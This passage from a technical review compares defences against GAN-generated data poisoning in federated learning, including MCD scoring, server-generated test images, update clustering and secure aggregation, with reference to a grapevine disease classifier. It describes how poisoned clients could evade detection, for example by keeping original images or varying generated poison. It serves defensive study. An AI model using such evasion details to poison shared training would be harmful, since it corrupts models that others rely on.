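3. It calculates baseline values from the trusted client and any other clients whose centroids and footprints are close to the trusted client's.
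4. It scores how far each client deviates from the baseline and excludes the ones with high scores.

If $Q_i$ is the set of points from client $i$, the two measures are

$$\bar\theta_i = \frac{1}{|Q_i|}\sum_{\theta \in Q_i} \theta \qquad\qquad \bar d_i = \frac{1}{|Q_i|}\sum_{\theta \in Q_i} \lVert \theta - \bar\theta_i \rVert$$

and the client's score is

$$h_i = \lambda_1 \frac{\lVert \bar\theta_i - \theta^{\text{base}} \rVert}{d^{\text{base}}} + \lambda_2 \,\big|d^{\text{base}} - \bar d_i\big|$$

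where $\theta^{\text{base}}$ and $d^{\text{base}}$ are the baseline centroid and footprint. Sun and colleagues set the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to 1 and 2. The server excludes any client whose score is more than $\delta$ times the median score, with $\delta$ between 1 and 3.

The two measures catch different attacks. The table shows an honest and a compromised client from each of two tests on Fashion-MNIST.

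| Attack | Client | Centroid | Footprint | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Honest | (−5.27, 1.53) | 3.92 | 0.65 |
| Label flipping | Compromised | (21.87, −0.58) | 3.07 | 8.74 |
| VagueGAN | Honest | (−0.56, 0.74) | 5.98 | 0.17 |
| VagueGAN | Compromised | (−2.52, 0.93) | 0.92 | 8.92 |

Label flipping moves the centroid far from the honest clients but leaves the footprint about the same. With VagueGAN, the centroid looks normal, but the footprint is much smaller. In the VagueGAN test, the four compromised clients had footprints between 0.92 and 1.35, while the 16 honest clients had footprints between 3.29 and 8.33.

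Sun and colleagues attribute the small footprints to the similarity of GAN-generated images. Local training draws images in random batches, so a client's model ends up in a slightly different place each time. The results spread out when the images are varied, because the batches push the model in different directions. Batches of similar images all push it in nearly the same direction, so a client that trains on them in every round uploads models that lie close together.

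### How well MCD detects poisoned clients

With six of 20 clients compromised and IID data, MCD found 5.8 of the six when the attackers used VagueGAN, all six when they flipped labels, with or without PoisonGAN, and 5.6 when they added light noise to real images. A detector that used UMAP, another way of reducing models to two dimensions, found only 0.7 of the six VagueGAN clients. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

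Sun and colleagues do not report how many honest clients MCD excluded. Accuracy returned almost to its normal level, but with IID data a federation can lose several honest clients without losing much accuracy. In their VagueGAN example, the median score is about 1.6, the highest honest score is 3.49 and the lowest compromised score is 7.9. Setting $\delta$ to 2.5 would separate the two groups, but setting it to 2 would exclude one honest client. They do not report which $\delta$ they used.

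The scores in that example also do not follow the printed formula. An honest client with a footprint of 8.33 has a score of 0.43, but the formula gives about 6. The scores fit a version that counts only footprints smaller than the baseline. Both versions rank the four compromised clients highest, so the discrepancy matters mainly to anyone reimplementing MCD.

Under MCD, the server makes its first check after 80 rounds, so the attack runs without interference until then. The grapevine training lasted only 50 rounds, so MCD would never have checked it with these settings. A shorter period might work there. In the MCD tests, the server drew five of 20 clients per round, so each client uploaded about 20 models in 80 rounds. If every vineyard takes part in every round, the server would already have 20 models from each after 20 rounds.

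A bigger problem is that the footprint may not reveal a client that keeps its original images. Suppose 19% of a compromised client's training images are generated, as when the attacker adds one for each leaf blight original, and they are so similar that they cause no variation. If the footprint depended only on random differences between batches, it would shrink by about 10%. Honest footprints in the VagueGAN test differed by a factor of 2.5, so a 10% reduction would not stand out. The contradictory labels could even increase the footprint, because batches with many generated leaves would push the model towards "healthy" and other batches would push it back.

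The centroid is more promising against the targeted attack. In the label-flipping test, the compromised clients' centroids were about eight baseline footprints away from the baseline. The correctly labelled leaf blight images on a compromised vineyard client would probably reduce that distance. If the distance halved to about four footprints, the compromised client would be only slightly farther from the baseline than one honest client was in the label-flipping test.

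An attacker who knows about MCD could also vary the poisoned images. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the defence depends on the attacker using the same generator throughout, and that a changing generator would be much harder to defend against. PCDM's more varied images already evaded MCD.

### Testing updates on images the server generates

Zafar and colleagues published a defence in March 2025 that needs neither clean images nor a history of updates. The server generates its own test images from the global model, much as PoisonGAN's attacker does to create poison. In each round:

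1. While the clients train, the server trains a conditional generator to produce images that the current global model assigns to a requested class. The global model itself stays fixed.
2. The server generates the same number of images for each class.
3. It runs each client's returned model on these images and records its accuracy or loss.
4. It averages only the models that score above a threshold.

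The generator never learns from real images, so its output may look unrealistic to a person. Zafar and colleagues argue that this does not matter as long as the images follow the global model's boundaries between classes, because poisoning shifts those boundaries. The threshold can be fixed or depend on that round's scores, for example their median.

The simulation had 100 clients, and the server drew ten of them each round. The table shows results, in per cent, for the more even of the two data splits with 20% of clients compromised. It includes Multi-Krum for comparison.

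| Dataset | Method | Label flippers detected | Honest clients rejected during label flipping | Backdoor attackers detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fixed threshold | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST | Median threshold | 99 | 35 | 99 |
| MNIST | Multi-Krum | 73 | 7 | 6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fixed threshold | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Median threshold | 99 | 35 | 37 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Multi-Krum | 72 | 8 | 1 |
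| CIFAR-10 | Fixed threshold | 100 | 3 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Median threshold | 99 | 33 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Multi-Krum | 73 | 8 | 0 |

The median threshold drops the lower half of the ten models in every round, so if two are compromised, it also drops three honest ones. This barely affected accuracy in these tests, but it could matter if a rejected client were the only one with images of a particular disease. The fixed threshold avoids this problem, but the server has to choose a suitable value for each model and dataset.

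The defence detected label flipping perfectly, but the attack was very conspicuous. Each compromised client changed every label to the next class and then multiplied its update by four. A model trained that way misclassifies nearly all the test images. Most versions of the defence missed the backdoored models on CIFAR-10 because the generated images do not contain the backdoor's trigger.

The targeted grapevine attack lies between these two cases. If a compromised vineyard's model misclassifies half of the generated leaf blight images and handles the other classes normally, its accuracy falls by 12.5 percentage points on a test set with four equal classes. Whether a threshold detects this drop depends on how much accuracy varies among the honest models.

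The test also depends on the global model. If that model already classifies many kinds of leaf blight as healthy, the test images will mostly show the kinds it still recognises, and a compromised client's model may classify those correctly and pass. The test would have been of little use in the first seven rounds of the degradation experiment, before the global model could tell the classes apart.

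Zafar and colleagues therefore assume a reasonably clean starting model. They tested this assumption with a backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, with 10% of clients compromised. When the attack began after five or ten clean rounds, it succeeded about 60% of the time. When it began after 100 clean rounds, the median threshold and a clustering version of the defence lowered the success rate to about 20%, though the later attacks may also have had fewer rounds to take effect. Even so, the grapevine attacker's early start could be an advantage here.

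Zafar and colleagues suggest three ways to get a clean start: training first with a few trusted clients, starting from a pre-trained model, or using robust aggregation in the early rounds. The first two could work for the vineyards. The third looks weak because the median, the trimmed mean and Krum let most of the grapevine poison through.

### Clustering the updates

Clustering methods sort the clients' updates into groups and exclude the groups that look abnormal. The server needs only the individual updates, not clean data or a trusted client. Nowroozi, Habibi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Federated Learning Security*, tested this approach against GAN-generated poison meant to degrade the model or cause targeted misclassification, the same two aims as the grapevine attacks. They report that both attacks did significant damage and that clustering reduced it by accurately filtering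 out poisoned updates. Their abstract gives no detection rates, so this result is hard to compare with those for MCD.

Other clustering methods have failed against generated images. Sun and colleagues tested two of them, LoMar and FedDMC, against VagueGAN, and neither separated the compromised clients from the honest ones. They failed even though Sun and colleagues had them flag clusters in which most clients were known to be malicious, which no real server would know.

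This doesn't contradict Nowroozi and colleagues' results. The same two methods worked against label flipping, both on its own and with PoisonGAN. Wrong labels probably make an update easier to recognise than VagueGAN's noisy but correctly labelled images do. Wrong labels also cause most of the harm in the grapevine attacks. But the original images on each compromised client would still bring its update closer to those of honest clients.

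A server can also cluster clients by how well their models perform instead of by their parameters. In one version of their defence, Zafar and colleagues split the clients into two groups by their models' scores on the generated images and kept the larger group. With 20% of clients compromised, this caught 87% of label-flipping clients on MNIST and all of them on CIFAR-10, and it rejected about 4% of honest clients on both datasets.

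Splitting the clients into exactly two groups is risky when there is no attack, because the smaller group then consists of honest clients. *Defending Federated Learning Against Model Poisoning Attacks* (Aloran, 2024) describes this problem in FLDetector, which predicts each client's updates from its history and flags clients that repeatedly deviate from the prediction. FLDetector makes two clusters whenever it can, even when another number would fit better, and so removes some honest clients. To fix this, Aloran first estimates the number of clusters from the data.

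Non-IID data make the problem worse, as they do for the aggregation rules. Even without an attacker, a server that keeps only the larger cluster may discard most of the federation's information about a disease.

### Which defences faced added images

Only the clean-data repair has clearly faced the grapevine attack itself. The table compares the tests.

| Defence | Generated poison in the tests | Original images | Other attacks tested |
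|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-data retraining | Mislabelled grapevine leaves | Kept with correct labels | None |
| MCD | VagueGAN | Replaced | Label flipping, added noise |
| MCD | PoisonGAN, adding 10% more images | Kept, but with one class relabelled | Same as above |
| Server-generated test images | None | Not applicable | Scaled label flipping, sign flipping, random noise, backdoors |
| Clustering by Nowroozi and colleagues | GAN images for both attack aims | Abstract does not specify | None mentioned in the abstract |

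Among the other tests, MCD's test with PoisonGAN is closest to the grapevine attack because it includes added images. But those attackers also relabelled every stored image of the source class, which probably accounts for most of the signal that MCD detected. To test MCD on the grapevine attack, researchers would need to leave the stored labels unchanged and vary the number of added images.

### When the server cannot see individual updates

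Many federations want to hide individual updates from the server, because an update can reveal something about the client's data. Secure aggregation does this by masking the updates. In a simple version, two clients agree on a random number for each parameter. One adds it to its value and the other subtracts it. If the true values are 0.50 and 0.60 and the random number is 7, the server receives 7.50 and −6.40. Neither value is informative, but they still sum to 1.10, so the server can calculate the correct average.

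Masking blocks most of these defences because it hides individual clients' models and updates from the server. MCD needs each client's models from many rounds, Zafar and colleagues' defence runs each client's model on the server's test images, and clustering compares the updates with each other. FLTrust, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum also need individual updates. Retraining on clean data needs only the finished global model, so it works with ordinary secure aggregation.

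Secure aggregation and robust aggregation are easy to confuse. Psychogyios and colleagues mention "secure aggregation techniques" in a figure caption, but they evidently mean robust aggregation, since a server could not apply Krum in the usual way to updates masked by secure aggregation.

In *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning*, Güler and Avestimehr (2020) present BREA, a protocol that combines masking with resistance to malicious clients. They describe it as the first to do so with a single server. In their experiments, training converged despite malicious clients, with accuracy comparable to ordinary federated learning. The protocol involves trade-offs between network size, the number of clients that can drop out and the strength of the privacy protection.

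A similar protocol for MCD would have to calculate each client's footprint over dozens of rounds without revealing any of the client's models. For the server-generated images, it would have to run every masked model on the whole test set, which is likely to take far more computation than adding up updates.
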